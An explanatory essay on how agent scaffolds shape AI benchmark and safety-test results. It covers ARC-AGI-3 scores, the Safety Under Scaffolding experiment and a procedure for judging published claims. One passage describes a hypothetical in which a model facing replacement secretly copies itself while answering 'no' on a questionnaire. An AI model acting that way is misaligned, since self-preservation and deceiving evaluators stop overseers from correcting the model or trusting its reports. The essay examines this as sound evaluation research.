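|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The scaffold accounts for 74% of the variance in these six scores, the model for 14% and their interaction for 12%. The ratio is 3.3, so this result supports the thesis. The ratio is this high partly because all three models score close to the maximum with an adapter, which leaves them almost no room to differ.

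Adding Sol's two scores, 13.3% and 38.3%, raises the model's share to 72% and lowers the scaffold's to 25%. These shares are rough because Sol's scores come from the public games. OpenAI released Sol only four months before GPT-6.2 Astra, yet including it reverses the result, so the thesis depends heavily on its restriction to models of comparable strength. Even within that restriction, the thesis's "often" goes beyond the evidence, because the size of scaffold effects varies widely across the crossed studies described earlier.

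The case for disclosing the scaffold is stronger than the thesis that the scaffold matters more than the model, and does not depend on it. A scaffold can spoil a comparison if it shifts scores by as much as the reported difference. Zhang and colleagues note that papers present gains of just 2 to 4 points as real advances in models.

### From a model's answers to an agent's actions

The same problem affects safety tests, many of which question a model without a scaffold. In one test that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe, the model plays a babysitter who must choose between exposing a child to a lethal danger and keeping the child safe. Choosing correctly shows that the model can recognise the right answer, but testers often take such answers as evidence of how the model would behave in use.

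Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young use "scaffold-generalization" for the necessary assumption that a model's answers about a described situation match what it does in that situation as an agent. They give reasons to doubt this assumption: an agent receives different inputs than a model answering questions, has more possible actions, interacts with its surroundings over time and processes information differently.

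Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give an example of how a questionnaire's inputs differ from an agent's. A questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow, point out that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. An agent working at that company would instead see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office gossip and a cheerful email about an update to the model. It would have to notice the replacement, work out what it meant and think of copying itself unprompted, so an honest "no" on the questionnaire might reveal little about what it would do. They accept that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

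A large experiment in David Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Gringras collected 62,808 graded answers from six frontier models in four configurations: direct access, a ReAct loop, a scaffold with critic agents, and a "map-reduce" scaffold that delegates parts of a task and combines the results. The tests cover social bias, false beliefs, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras registered the analysis in advance and kept the graders unaware of the configuration.

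On average, the ReAct and critic scaffolds changed the rate of safe answers by less than 1 percentage point, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for practical equivalence. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14. But *Safety Under Scaffolding* attributes 40% to 89% of that loss to the scaffold disrupting the answer format. For example, a scaffold that splits up a multiple-choice prompt can separate the question from its answer options. Without the format effect, the loss is 0.8 to 4.4 points.

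The averages conceal larger differences between models. The policy brief for *Safety Under Scaffolding* gives the change for each one in percentage points.

| Model | Safe answers with direct access | ReAct | Critic agents | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | −2.0 | −1.1 | −11.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.6% | −0.3 | −3.5 | −10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.2% | −6.0 | +0.2 | −2.1 |
| Llama 4 | 79.2% | +1.9 | +3.3 | −3.3 |
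| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.2% | −1.1 | −0.3 | −15.3 |
| Mistral Large | 76.0% | −1.4 | −3.4 | −3.2 |

ReAct made Gemini's answers less safe and Llama's slightly safer. A model's score with direct access did not predict how much its score would drop with map-reduce. The effect of a configuration varied between models by far too much to be due to chance, so a configuration with a small average effect can still have a large effect on a particular model.

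The experiment also doesn't address the main objection to questionnaires, which is that answers may not predict actions. Gringras put benchmark questions through scaffolds, so the models still answered questions and did not act in an environment. The results are good evidence that two common scaffolds change such answers little on average. Showing that the answers predict actions would require giving the same models both the questionnaire and a realistic task with tools, then comparing the results.

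Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish capabilities from propensities, which are a system's tendencies to behave in certain ways. It makes sense to test a capability by searching for the scaffold that gets the best result. But a propensity has no best scaffold, because a model may be careful in one configuration and reckless in another, so an evaluator should credit a safe propensity only to the configurations that showed it.

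### A procedure for judging a published claim

1. Write down the configuration: the model's version and reasoning effort, the scaffold, the tools, the budget and the set of tasks. If the developer has not disclosed the scaffold, credit the score to the configuration and go no further.
2. Find the comparison behind the claim. Check that both scores come from the same tasks and the same grading, and that only one part of the configuration changed.
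3. Compare the difference with the variation between identical runs. If there was only one run, treat small differences as unproven.
4. List what the scaffold adds. Preserving the model's own work may release an ability. If the scaffold adds facts, procedures or code for these tasks, look for results on unfamiliar tasks and for controls with a simple rule or a weaker model.
5. See which other models the authors tested. A result from one model, or from several of equal strength, does not establish a general rule about scaffolds.
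6. Match the verb to the evidence. "Scored" needs only the result, and "can" needs a success that the scaffold did not supply. "Tends to" needs tests of the agent in the conditions of use, while "reasons like a chemist" needs an examination of its traces.
7. Rewrite the claim with its conditions included.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that "Astra also saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". This omits the adapter, the reasoning effort and the much lower standard score. "Saturates" also suggests that the benchmark can no longer separate models, although Astra scored well below the maximum in the standard setup. The evidence supports this version: "In a single run at high reasoning effort, with OpenAI's features for preserving reasoning and compacting history, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games; its best score through the interface common to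 all developers was 62.7%."
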